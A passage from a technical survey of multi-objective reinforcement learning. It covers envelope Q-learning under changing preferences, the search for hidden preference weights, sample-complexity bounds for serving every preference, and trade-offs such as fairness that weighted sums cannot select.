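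An agent that acts under the same preference weights for a long time tends to forget how to act under others. Its replay buffer also fills with experience that suits only the current weights. If the cart has been mining only the first ore, it has few recent examples of mining the second to learn from when prices change.

Abels and colleagues address the forgetting by training on each transition under both the current weights and one randomly chosen earlier weight vector. To keep the data varied, they add a second buffer, diverse experience replay, which stores whole episodes and, when full, discards those that add least to the variety of returns. The table shows the average regret per episode in Minecart, where lower is better.

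| Agent | Sparse changes | Sparse, diverse replay | Regular changes | Regular, diverse replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, retrained for the current weights | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.430 |
| A stored set of separate networks | 0.255 | 0.191 | 0.718 | 0.746 |
| Conditioned network, current weights only | 0.347 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.240 |
| Conditioned network, random earlier weights only | 0.288 | 0.220 | 0.278 | 0.287 |
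| Conditioned network, both | 0.253 | 0.180 | 0.222 | 0.219 |

Diverse replay helps every agent when the preference weights change rarely, but ordinary experience is varied enough when they change regularly. The separate networks do badly under regular changes because none trains long enough to predict returns accurately. The agent uses these predictions to choose among the networks, so it ends up favouring old ones that overestimate their returns.

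Yang and colleagues did not test envelope Q-learning under these conditions. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper noted that the comparison with Abels and colleagues was not a perfect match for this reason. The closest evidence is the variant in the fourth row of the table, which, like envelope Q-learning, trains on randomly drawn preferences without favoring the current one. It had more regret than the full method in every column. An envelope agent would probably also adapt slowly if it had to learn while in use, so it is better suited to cases where training can finish beforehand.

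With either approach, the agent doesn't plan for the change itself. The value $Q(s,a,\omega)$ is calculated as if the agent will follow the policy for $\omega$ from then on, so the agent acts as if the current weights will last. For example, a cart with room for one unit of ore might load when the weights on two ores are 0.7 and 0.3, and sell after the weights have swapped. It would load the first ore and get a utility of 0.3, when the second would have given 0.7.

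### Self-driving vehicles that choose their own network

Priorities can also change during a drive. Yan and Tabassum (2025), in *Generalized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Envelope Updates in URLLC-enabled Vehicular Networks*, apply envelope Q-learning to self-driving vehicles that need a fast and very reliable data connection. They argue that avoiding collisions may matter less on an emptier highway, and that the connection matters more when a vehicle is stationary in a traffic jam or car park.

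In the simulation, five controlled vehicles share a five-lane highway with other traffic. At each step, a vehicle picks one of five driving actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, and one of three rules for choosing a base station. Some stations are conventional, while others use terahertz frequencies, which offer more bandwidth but only over short distances. Frequent switching between stations interrupts the connection.

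The agent has two objectives. The transport reward is higher when the vehicle drives fast, keeps to the right-hand lane and stays on the road, and lower when it collides. The communication reward is the data rate, adjusted for the number of vehicles sharing the station and reduced when the vehicle switches stations often.

This grouping limits which preferences a passenger can express. Speed and collisions both belong to the transport objective, where their coefficients are fixed at 0.4 and 1. A passenger who wants slower and safer driving can't ask for it by changing $\omega$, which only weighs transport as a whole against communication. Safety would have to be a separate objective for the passenger to give it more weight.

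Yan and Tabassum compare their envelope agent with one that uses deep Q-learning (Q-learning with a neural network) on the sum of the two rewards. They report that their agent improves the transport reward by 12.7%, the communication reward by 18.9% and the rate of switching by 12.3%. It also has the highest total reward in 14 of the 16 combinations of target speed and number of vehicles that they tabulate.

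However, most of the envelope agent's lead over plain deep Q-learning seems to come from double Q-learning rather than from its use of preferences. Like the plain version, a third agent in that table trains on the summed reward, but it uses double Q-learning, as the envelope agent does. Averaged over the 16 settings, the envelope agent's total is 12.9% above that of plain deep Q-learning but only 4.4% above that of this third agent.

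Adding the two rewards amounts to weighting them equally, which is the preference the two competing agents were trained for. The envelope agent deserves credit for beating specialists at their own preference, but this is weak evidence that it adapts well, and the preference never changes during a drive in any of the experiments. According to the abstract, the agent can also infer preferences from a few samples, but the paper includes no test of this.

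To handle changing traffic, Yan and Tabassum propose training a pool of models for different numbers of vehicles and base stations, then selecting the one that best matches current conditions. This is sensible, because changing the preference $\omega$ alone can only reflect a change in what matters, and heavier traffic also changes how the environment behaves.

They present double Q-learning as an improvement on the 2019 algorithm, which they say used REINFORCE, a method that makes choices more likely when they lead to high returns. But Yang and colleagues had already trained their network with double Q-learning, and used REINFORCE only to search for hidden preferences.

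### Searching for a hidden preference

That search is for a new task where the agent receives a scalar reward but not the weights behind it. Yang and colleagues freeze the trained network, so $\omega$ is the only thing left to adjust. They draw $\omega$ from a Gaussian distribution, truncated so that every draw is a valid preference. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ is fixed, and its mean $\mu$ has one non-negative component per objective, with the components summing to one. The aim is to find the mean that leads to the highest expected return:

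$$\max_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\mathcal{D}(\mu,\sigma)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \;\big|\; \text{policy for } \omega\,\big]\Big].$$

They do this with a combination of REINFORCE and random search. Leaving the truncation aside, the basic REINFORCE step after an episode with preference $\omega$ and scalar return $G$ is

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \eta\,(G-b)\,\frac{\omega-\mu}{\sigma^2},$$

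where $\eta$ is a step size and $b$ is an average of recent returns. Draws that did better than average pull the mean towards them, and draws that did worse push it away.

Suppose the hidden preference is (0.8, 0.2) in the earlier three-action problem, where A yields (1, 0), B yields (0, 1) and C yields (0.6, 0.6). The mean weight on objective 1 starts at 0.5, and the first three draws are 0.7, 0.45 and 0.3. The network chooses A, C and B, and the agent observes returns of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.53. The draw of 0.7 pulls the mean up because its return was above average. The draw of 0.3 also pushes the mean up, because it was below the mean and its return was below average. The draw of 0.45 was also below the mean, but its return was slightly above average, so it pulls the mean down a little. Overall, the mean rises toward the hidden weight of 0.8.

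If the network serves every preference optimally, this search cannot get stuck on a wrong peak, at least along a straight line. Let $R$ be the return the network achieves for some preference $\omega$, and $R'$ its return for a preference $\omega'$ on the straight line from $\omega$ to the hidden preference $\omega^*$. Since each return is best for its own preference,

$$\omega^\top(R'-R) \le 0 \le \omega'^\top(R'-R).$$

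The utility of the difference $R'-R$ changes linearly along the line from $\omega$ to $\omega^*$. It doesn't fall between $\omega$ and $\omega'$, so it can't fall between $\omega'$ and $\omega^*$ either, and $\omega^{*\top}(R'-R) \ge 0$. Moving straight towards the hidden preference therefore never lowers the return the agent observes.

Changing the preference may leave the return unchanged, though. If the mean starts at 0.2 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, almost every draw is below 0.4, so the network always plays B and the returns can't be used to tell which way to move the mean. A larger $\sigma$ avoids this, but the agent then keeps trying unsuitable preferences for longer, and the user has to put up with the results in the meantime.

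The procedure assumes that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of the objectives used in training. If the reward in a new fruit-tree task depended on a seventh nutrient, the search would still return six weights that add up to one. It never checks whether those weights can explain the rewards, so it would give no warning.

### Fifteen episodes with fruit, a hundred with Mario

Yang and colleagues tested the search on six versions of the fruit tree task, each with a hidden preference for a single nutrient. The agent had 15 episodes per version. The inferred weight on the preferred nutrient was 0.96 for protein, 0.91 for carbohydrates, 0.95 for fats, and 0.75 each for vitamins and minerals.

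The Super Mario test used five versions of the game, each rewarding one of the five objectives, with 100 episodes per version. The scalarised agent went through the same procedure.

| Objective that the game rewards | Weight on it, scalarised | Largest weight, scalarised | Weight on it, envelope | Largest weight, envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.23 | Survival | 0.53 | Progress |
| Time | 0.14 | Survival | 0.22 | Survival |
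| Survival | 0.09 | Coins | 0.35 | Survival |
| Coins | 0.12 | Survival | 0.70 | Coins |
| Enemies | 0.07 | Coins | 0.23 | Coins |

The envelope agent put its largest weight on the right objective in three of the five games, while the scalarised agent did so in none. On average, the envelope agent gave the right objective a weight of 0.41, and the scalarised agent gave it 0.13. Weighting all five objectives equally, without any search, would have given it 0.20.

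Yang and colleagues call the envelope agent's results a good alignment with the true preferences. This description fits the fruit tree results but overstates the Mario results. In the Mario game that rewards time, all five inferred weights are between 0.14 and 0.25, so the search barely moved away from equal weights. The Mario agent also gained almost nothing on average by adapting to a known preference. If its behaviour hardly depends on $\omega$, little about $\omega$ can be inferred from its returns.

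They also ran the search on the ordinary game score. The largest weights were 0.37 on progress and 0.23 on time, which fits the usual human strategy of running for the flag. These weights are plausible, but there is no true preference to check them against.

The published tables also list only the weights, not the utility that the agent achieved with them. This matters because a wrong weight can be harmless or even useful. Consider the reversed agent from the previous section, which gives action A to users who want B and vice versa. If a user who wants A lets this agent search, it settles on a low weight for objective 1, because it plays A at low weights. The inferred preference is then badly wrong, but the user gets the right action. Searching by return can thus compensate for a network that responds to its input in the wrong direction, which stating the true preference can't do. The scalarised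 Mario agent may have benefited in this way, but we can't determine that from the weights alone.

In the tests where the hidden preference was known, it was always for a single objective, so we don't know how well the search finds a preference that mixes objectives. The same NeurIPS reviewer called the recovery of weights the paper's least well-studied contribution. The reviewer also doubted that a Gaussian was the right assumption and suggested Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the outcome depends on the preference and uses it to choose what to try next.

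Demirel and colleagues later used this approach for mobile networks. An operator describes in words what the network should achieve, such as wide coverage with low energy use, and a small language model turns the description into a formal template of objectives and constraints. Fine-tuning raised the share of templates the model got entirely right from 11.3% to 98%. Bayesian optimisation then adjusts the preference given to an envelope Q-learning controller until the measured performance meets the template. The controller may have to act in under a millisecond, while the preference changes only every few hundred milliseconds or more slowly. Here $\omega$ is a control setting rather than a record of what somebody values, so any weights that meet the operator's request are acceptable.

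### Why good behaviour does not identify the weights

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why the inferred weights differ from the true ones: the network has not learned the trade-offs perfectly, and similar preferences may lead to policies with the same expected return. Better training would fix only the first problem.

In the three-action problem, A is the best action for every $w$ above 0.6. Users with $w = 0.65$ and $w = 1$ both always want A, so watching an agent serve them perfectly would not reveal which user has which weight. The search has the same limitation. With a mean of 0.75 and a $\sigma$ of 0.05, about 99.9% of draws are above 0.6 and earn the same return, so the returns give no reason to move the mean further. The inferred weights of 0.75 on vitamins and minerals, where the true weight was 1, may already select the best fruit.

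The same effect occurs in Minecart, a larger problem. Abels and colleagues divide its weight space into seven regions, each with its own optimal policy. Observing optimal behaviour can therefore narrow the preference down to one of these regions but no further.

The ambiguity does no harm as long as the available returns stay the same. But suppose the agent settles on $w = 0.95$ for a user whose true weight is 0.65, and a new action D then becomes available with a return of (0.9, 0.5). D is better than A for every $w$ below 5/6. The agent keeps playing A, which gives this user 0.65, while D would have given 0.76.

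Scalar rewards contain more information than this search uses. If the agent knows the vector return of each action, one episode with A reveals the weight on objective 1, because the scalar return of (1, 0) is $w$. In the fruit tree, six fruits with linearly independent nutrient vectors would give six equations for six weights, so fifteen episodes would be more than enough if the rewards are free of noise. Extra episodes could test the assumption of a weighted sum. In the three-action problem, returns of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B imply 0.6 for C, and any other result would show that a weighted sum does not fully describe the preferences.

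The agent receives only scalar rewards in the new task, so it would have to rely on its own predictions of the vector returns. An envelope network, unlike the scalarised baseline, makes such predictions. But the loss that dominates late in training, $L^B$, compares only utilities and can leave the predicted vectors inaccurate. The search by return avoids this problem because it never uses those vectors to explain the rewards.

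### Demonstrations and comparisons

A user who can't state weights may also be unable to score every episode. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent looks for a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations. Yang and colleagues consider this effective when the hidden preference is fixed and demonstrations are available, but they wanted a method that serves many preferences without demonstrations.

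Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert maximises an unknown weighted sum of known features, which is very close to a hidden preference over known objectives. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose expected feature totals match the expert's. It may never recover the expert's weights, but if the agent's return is within 0.05 of the expert's on every objective, its utility is within 0.05 of the expert's for any preference, because the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

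The user must be able to perform the task well, which is reasonable to expect for driving but not for running a restaurant hotline. A poor demonstration is also misleading. Someone who plays C because they haven't noticed A will appear to have a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever their true preference is.

Choosing between two outcomes requires less skill. If the user prefers return $x$ to return $y$, then $\omega^\top(x-y) \ge 0$, which rules out part of the preference space. In the three-action problem, asking whether the user prefers A to C and whether they prefer B to C is always enough to find the best action. Hypothetical outcomes can narrow the weights further. A user prefers (1, 0) to $(c, c)$ exactly when $w$ is above $c$, so each well-chosen $c$ halves the remaining range, and seven answers locate $w$ to within 0.01. However, people find hypothetical trade-offs harder to judge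 than real alternatives, and some of their answers will be wrong.

Here is what each kind of evidence would reveal about a user with $w = 0.7$ in the three-action problem.

| Evidence | What the user has to do | What the agent learns about $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weights | Know the weights and the reward scales | 0.7 |
| Scalar rewards, search by return | Score every episode, including bad ones | Above 0.6 |
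| Scalar rewards, known vector returns | Score a few different outcomes | 0.7 |
| A demonstration | Perform the task well | Above 0.6 |
| A choice between A and C | Pick one | Above 0.6 |
| A further choice between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.8) | Pick one, hypothetically | Between 0.6 and 0.8 |

Mu and colleagues combined pairwise comparisons with the envelope update, using the answers to learn the rewards themselves. This helps when nobody has written down a reliable reward for each objective, which the other methods in the table require. But a reward model has far more unknowns than a short list of weights, so it should need many more answers. Where the objectives are already well defined, it makes more sense to use the few answers a user is willing to give to learn the weights.

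## How much data is needed to serve every preference

An agent can act on a user's weights only if it has already learned enough about its environment. Several papers since 2020 have worked out how much data an agent needs to be ready for every preference. With a simulator, the known worst-case data requirement for $m$ objectives has fallen from proportional to $m$ to proportional to $\log m$.

### One dataset for all users

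After training, the agent has a rule that returns a policy $\pi_\omega$ for any preference $\omega$. Write $V^*_\omega(s)$ for the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve for $\omega$ from state $s$, and $V^{\pi_\omega}_\omega(s)$ for the expected utility of $\pi_\omega$. The uniform guarantee, as Wang defines it, is

$$\Pr\Big[\,V^*_\omega(s)-V^{\pi_\omega}_\omega(s)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } \omega \text{ and all } s\,\Big]\;\ge\;1-\delta.$$

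Here $\varepsilon$ is the error users will tolerate, and $\delta$ is the probability that the training data are so unrepresentative that the agent exceeds this error for at least one user.

A guarantee for each fixed preference is weaker than a uniform guarantee, which covers all preferences at once. Suppose there are 20 possible preferences, and every dataset leads to a bad policy for exactly one of them, with each preference equally likely to be that one. A user whose preference is fixed in advance then gets a good policy with probability 95%, but no dataset gives good policies for all 20. A user who studies the trained agent before choosing a preference could always pick the one with the bad policy. The uniform guarantee also covers preferences chosen this way.

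It also covers mixtures of objectives, such as the equal weighting under which action C is best in the three-action problem. But Wang points out that returning more policies doesn't by itself require more data, since the same observations may support all of them.

### Envelope value iteration with a simulator

Zhou and colleagues assume a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent requests. The agent already knows the reward functions, so it needs data only to estimate the transition probabilities. They measure the amount of data by the number of requests to the simulator.

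Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so utilities lie between 0 and $H$. For a single known reward, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ requests are necessary and sufficient to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 10, this formula gives 1.6 million requests.

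The method of Zhou and colleagues, model-based envelope value iteration, requests $N$ next states for every state and action and uses their relative frequencies as estimated probabilities. It then repeatedly applies the envelope operator in the estimated environment. The resulting utilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal ones for every preference, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the total number of requests is about

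$$\frac{m\,SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $m$ comes from a fine grid that the proof lays over the preferences. The proof applies the single-reward result at every grid point and covers the gaps between points using the fact that optimal utilities change gradually with the weights. With six objectives, the bound on the grid's size in the example is $2{,}400^6$, or about $2\times10^{20}$ points. The estimates have to be accurate at all the points at once, but the data needed for this grow only with the logarithm of their number, $6\log 2{,}400$. The envelope operator does not contribute to the factor, because its convergence determines only the number of sweeps, which is 47 in the example for any number of objectives.

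Zhou and colleagues conclude that learning for all preferences is essentially as hard as learning $m$ objectives separately. Their theorem shows only that this much data is enough, and they left finding the minimum needed with several objectives to future work.

The theorem also applies to estimated utilities, not to the agent's behaviour. If each estimate can be off by $\varepsilon$, the action that looks best can be $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best action, and an agent that makes this mistake at every step can lose $2\varepsilon H$ in total. In the example, this loss is 10, the entire range of utilities. Wang notes that combining a preference grid with sharper single-reward results gives a guarantee for policies, with the same factor $m$.

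### Exploring before anyone has a preference

A robot or a telephone assistant can't jump to any state it likes. Wu, Braverman and Yang (*Accommodating Picky Customers*, 2020) study an agent that learns from whole episodes of $H$ steps, each starting from the same state. In what they call preference-free exploration, the agent collects episodes without knowing any preference, then must produce a good policy for any $\omega$ without new data. Their example is a self-driving car whose developers can't know whether a future passenger will want a steady ride or fast acceleration.

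Wu and colleagues' agent ignores the objectives while exploring by setting all their weights to zero. It plans to collect bonuses for visiting states and actions, and these bonuses shrink with repeated visits, so it seeks out whatever it has tried least. When given a preference, it computes a policy from the data available at each stage of exploration and picks one of these policies at random. Wu and colleagues prove that about $\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough when $\varepsilon$ is small. They also state that any method needs at least $\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$, which would make their agent's dependence on the number of objectives optimal.

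In 2026, Wang found a fault in the proof of this lower bound. The proof uses an environment in which the agent takes one action and lands in one of $m$ outcome states, each rewarding a different objective. Every action reaches each outcome with a probability within $\varepsilon/m$ of $1/m$. Two actions therefore differ by at most $2\varepsilon/m$ in the probability of any outcome, and by at most the same amount in utility, since the weights sum to one. According to a lemma in the proof, an agent needs a lot of data to get within $\varepsilon/12$ of the best action here. But with 24 or more objectives, every action is already that close, so the agent needs no data.

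Wu and colleagues took the lemma from work on arbitrary rewards, where many outcomes can each have a reward of 1. Weights that sum to one can't produce such a reward in this environment. The error doesn't affect their algorithm or its upper bound, but it also undermines their lower bound for agents that receive a new preference in every episode, because that proof uses the same lemma.

A related result suggests that the factor could be much smaller. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must serve a known list of $M$ rewards, but not their mixtures. Running a separate algorithm for each reward would multiply the number of episodes by $M$. Their agent pools all its transitions in one model and needs about $SAH^3\log M/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. In each phase, it computes an optimistic and a cautious estimate of the utility it achieves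 on each reward, then practises more on the rewards where the two estimates are furthest apart.

Chen and Zhang also prove that the amount of data any method needs includes a factor of at least $\min\{\log M, S\}$. An agent that serves every weighting also serves each objective alone, so this bound should carry over to preference-free exploration, although their proof lets the transition probabilities change during an episode. It therefore appears to be an open question whether the amount of data needed to explore for every weighting grows like $m$ or like $\log m$.

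### From $m$ to its logarithm

For agents with a simulator, Wang answered the corresponding question in November 2026. Up to factors that are logarithmic in $S$, $A$, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$, the number of requests that is both necessary and sufficient for the uniform guarantee in the worst case is

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ \log(em)\},$$

where $\log$ is the natural logarithm and $e \approx 2.718$, so that the factor is 1 for a single objective.

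The agent requests the same number of next states for every state and action and uses them to estimate the transition probabilities. When a user supplies a preference, the agent rounds the weighted reward to one from a finite set and computes the best policy for the rounded reward in the estimated environment. This simple method doesn't use the envelope update.

The collection consists of averages of a fixed number $k$ of the original rewards, with repeats allowed. For example, the weighting (0.7, 0.3) gives the average of seven copies of the first reward and three of the second. Wang shows that every weighted reward is within $\eta$ of some such average, at every state and action, once $k$ is about $\log(4SA)/(2\eta^2)$. There are at most $m^k$ of these averages, and the logarithm of that number is $k\log m$, which is why $\log m$ replaces $m$.

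However, $k$ grows quickly as $\eta$ shrinks. Applying the single-reward result to every reward in a sufficiently fine collection would multiply the data by about $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, or 400 in the example. Wang avoids this increase by using the overlap in the data that nearby preferences need, which is most of it. In the example, the optimal utilities for (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49) differ by at most 0.2. Once the agent has a good estimate of the first, it only has to estimate the difference, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. That range is 25 times narrower than the range from 0 to 10, so the same absolute accuracy requires up to 625 times less data.

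The proof therefore starts with a coarse collection and moves to finer ones, halving $\eta$ at each level and estimating only the change in utility. The logarithm of the number of pairs to compare grows like $1/\eta^2$, while the variance of each change shrinks like $\eta^2$. These effects cancel, so every level contributes about the same error, and the number of levels is only logarithmic in $H/\varepsilon$. The harder part is that neighbouring rewards can have different optimal policies. Wang handles this by bounding the variance of the differences between optimal utilities even in that case.

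The alternative factor $S$ comes from planning directly for the requested reward. With enough data, this works for every reward between 0 and 1, however many objectives there are. But $S$ is smaller than $\log(em)$ only when $m$ is very large. With 20 states, there would have to be more than 178 million objectives.

To show that no method can do much better, Wang constructs an environment with a hidden pattern. An action usually leads back to the same state, but about once in $H$ tries it leads to one of $d$ outcomes. In each pair of actions, one reaches all the outcomes with equal probability and the other slightly favours a hidden half of them. Each subset of outcomes has its own objective, which makes $2^d$ objectives. A user who cares about a given subset wants the second action only if it makes that subset more likely. An agent that serves all these users well must learn the whole pattern,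 which takes data proportional to $d$, or about $\log m$. The factor $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ arises because detecting a bias of order $\varepsilon/H$ requires reaching an outcome about $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ times, and each time takes about $H$ requests.

A variant of this construction uses only users who care about a single objective, and it gives the same dependence on $m$ when the number of actions is fixed. So in the worst case, requiring one dataset to support good policies for mixtures of the $m$ objectives, and not only for each objective separately, increases the amount of data needed by at most logarithmic factors.

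### What the factors mean for six and a hundred objectives

The table applies the two formulas to the example with 100 states, leaving out all constants and the other logarithmic factors.

| Objectives | Factor $m$ | Factor $\log(em)$ | Requests with $m$ | Requests with $\log(em)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 2.8 | 9.6 million | 4.5 million |
| 100 | 100 | 5.6 | 160 million | 9.0 million |

For six objectives, as in the fruit tree task, the difference is too small to mean much, because Wang's upper bound leaves out a factor of up to $L^3$, where $L = \log(eSAH^2/\varepsilon)$, and in the example $L^3$ is about 1,900. For 100 objectives the difference is larger, but still far smaller than what the formulas omit. The result shows how the amount of data needed grows as a designer adds objectives, but it can't predict how much data a particular agent will need.

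With the explicit constants from the proofs, six objectives and $\delta = 0.05$, the stated condition for the rounding method requires about $1.4\times10^{16}$ requests, while the condition for planning directly requires about $3.2\times10^{13}$. Wang's agent uses whichever method needs less data, so here it would plan directly, and its data requirement would not depend on $m$. Rounding needs less data only above about 70,000 states. The proofs use loose bounds, so a real agent would probably need far less data than these figures.

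All four theorems apply to tabular problems, and their bounds grow with the number of states, so they give no useful figure for an agent that sees video frames or conversations. They assume known reward functions, and the two simulator results also assume that the agent can query any state. Wang counts only simulator queries, not the computation needed to find each policy.

The theorems also do not show that an envelope network attains any of these rates. The network explores by itself, updates by gradient descent and may settle on poor values even with plentiful data. In the fruit tree of depth 6, every move has a fixed result, so 126 transitions, one for each direction at each of the 63 forks, are enough to describe the whole environment. The envelope agent collected 30,000 transitions and still missed a few fruits, so the misses were not due to a shortage of data.

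### Learning for every possible reward

In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Chen, Hung and colleagues proposed using reward-free learning, which prepares the agent for any reward function rather than only for weighted sums of known objectives. In Wang's setting, this broader preparation raises the worst-case factor from $\log(em)$ to about $S$, but Chen and colleagues expected that practising on extra rewards would help a network learn about its environment.

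Their method, MORL-FB, separates where a policy goes from what those places are worth. Let $M^\pi(s,a,s',a')$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent will take action $a'$ in state $s'$, if it starts with $a$ in $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. For any reward function $R$,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a,s',a')\,R(s',a').$$

The visit counts do not depend on $R$, so an agent that has learned them can evaluate the policy under a new reward without further training. The table of counts would be too large to store, so two networks, $F$ and $B$, approximate each count by the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$. The vector $z$ represents the task, and the agent computes it by averaging $B(s,a)R(s,a)$ over stored transitions. For a user with preference $\omega$, $R$ is the weighted reward $\omega^\top r$, and the agent takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

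The original reward-free version of this method draws $z$ at random during training and did poorly on multi-objective tasks. With exact averages, the vectors for all preferences are combinations of $m$ fixed vectors, in a space that has 300 dimensions in the tuned version of MORL-FB. Random draws mostly fall outside these combinations, so the agent trains mostly on irrelevant tasks. Chen and colleagues instead draw a preference and compute $z$ from a small batch of transitions. Sampling noise makes the vectors vary, but they stay close to those for tasks a user might set. A second loss trains the agent's predictions on the weighted rewards it observes. On a four-legged robot with three objectives, removing either change made the results worse.

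On six simulated robot tasks with up to five objectives, MORL-FB had the highest or nearly the highest average utility after 3 million steps, over five training runs. It also outperformed each baseline under most preferences. Chen and colleagues ran one baseline, PD-MORL, without its preliminary training runs because those require extra data. Another baseline, envelope Q-learning, works only on the tasks with discrete actions.

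Two further tests bear more directly on unknown preferences. In the first, the agents trained only on single-objective preferences and equal weights (four preferences for three objectives). When tested on all weightings, MORL-FB lost little performance, while PD-MORL and Q-Pensieve lost a good deal. In the second, a hopping robot trained on two objectives and was then tested, without retraining, on weightings that included one or two new objectives, such as jump height. MORL-FB managed this, but the original reward-free method did not. An envelope network has no input for a new objective, so it would need retraining.

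These results support a compromise more than purely reward-free learning, because the method worked well only after its designers steered it back towards weighted sums of the given objectives. It has no guarantee like Wang's, and Chen and colleagues name exploration as its main weakness, especially where rewards are rare. If the robot has never jumped, it has little stored data from which to learn how to serve a user who values height.

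## Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot select

Even with unlimited data, an agent that maximises a weighted sum will never choose certain trade-offs, such as the guinea pig's fourth stash of food. Suppose an agent has three deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, with returns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the weights on the two objectives are $w$ and $1-w$, the policies' weighted sums are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. The larger of $w$ and $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the agent never chooses the third policy. That policy is still on the Pareto front of the deterministic policies, because neither of the others dominates it.

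Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat each objective as the benefit to a different person. An agent that maximizes an equally weighted sum will give one person 10 and another 0 rather than give both 4. They also simulated a taxi that earns a separate reward for each route it serves, and searched a grid for the weights that gave the fairest service. No weights made the taxi serve all the routes, so the weighted sum did worse on fairness than every other method they tried.

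Yang and colleagues accept this limit. Their diagram of a Pareto front includes a point in a concave part of the front that no weights select, and they leave it out of the set the agent should learn. They made the front convex in their version of Deep Sea Treasure, so it has no such points.

### What a coin toss settles

An agent could toss a coin before each run and follow the first policy on heads and the second on tails. Its average return would be (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the third policy's (0.4, 0.4). If the agent may randomise and the user cares only about averages, the third policy is not worth having. For example, a commuter who wants to spend less time travelling over the year cares only about the average.

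A good average over many patients doesn't help a patient choosing a treatment. If the objectives are a cure and freedom from side effects, each patient gets either (1, 0), a cure with side effects, or (0, 1), no cure and no side effects. Someone who needs a tolerable result on both objectives every time should prefer (0.4, 0.4).

In longer tasks, how the agent mixes its actions also matters. Suppose it faces the same choice at every step, with rewards of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C, and a discount factor of 0.9.

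| Policy | Average return | Return in a single run |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss, then always A or always B | (5, 5) | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| A new coin toss at every step | (5, 5) | Varies, with a standard deviation of 1.15 per objective |
| A and B in turn | (5.26, 4.74) | (5.26, 4.74) |
| Always C | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

Taking turns beats C on both objectives in every run, without any randomness. The patient can't take turns, because they decide only once. Taking turns also requires the agent to remember its last action, which the state doesn't record. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites two general results about memory. White proved in 1982 that deterministic policies with memory can dominate deterministic policies without it. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2006 that randomised policies without memory can reach every Pareto-optimal average return,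 provided all objectives have the same discount factor.

### Average return and average utility

The commuter applies a utility function $u$ after averaging over runs, while the patient applies it before averaging. If $R$ is the vector return of one run, the commuter maximises $u(\mathbb{E}[R])$, called the scalarised expected return, and the patient maximises $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$, called the expected scalarised return.

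Take the utility $u(R) = \sqrt{R_1R_2}$, known as Nash welfare, which is zero if either objective gets nothing.

| Policy | Average return | Utility of the average return | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two criteria rank the policies in opposite orders. This can't happen with a weighted sum, because $\omega^\top\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}[\omega^\top R]$. If objective 1 has weight 0.7, the coin toss is worth 0.7 half the time and 0.3 the other half. That averages 0.5, which is also the utility of (0.5, 0.5). For a concave utility such as Nash welfare, the average utility can't exceed the utility of the average return.

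Fan and colleagues choose average utility because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. This makes the problem much harder. They prove that even getting arbitrarily close to the highest average Nash welfare is computationally intractable in general. The proof turns dividing indivisible goods among people into a deterministic decision process, in which each state presents one item and each action gives it to one person. By contrast, an efficient method exists for maximising the Nash welfare of the average return with randomised policies.

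A policy that looks only at the current state can also do very badly on average utility. In another of their examples, one of $n$ people, chosen at random, receives a reward. The agent then chooses one person to leave out, and everyone else gets a reward. An agent that remembers who received the first reward leaves that person out and achieves a Nash welfare of 1. An agent without memory guesses correctly with probability $1/n$, so with ten people it averages 0.1.

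Some users may care about more than either criterion captures. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines Pareto optimality for the whole distribution of returns, with autonomous driving as a motivating case.

### Choosing step by step in Space Traders

An agent that chooses one step at a time can fail when the utility is non-linear, even if the user cares only about the average return. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a problem called Space Traders. A ship carries goods to another planet and returns with the payment. It has three routes in each direction, and a failure on either leg ends the mission.

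| Route | Outward: chance of success | Outward: mean time | Return: chance of success | Return: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.00 | 12 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Direct | 0.90 | 5.5 | 0.90 | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

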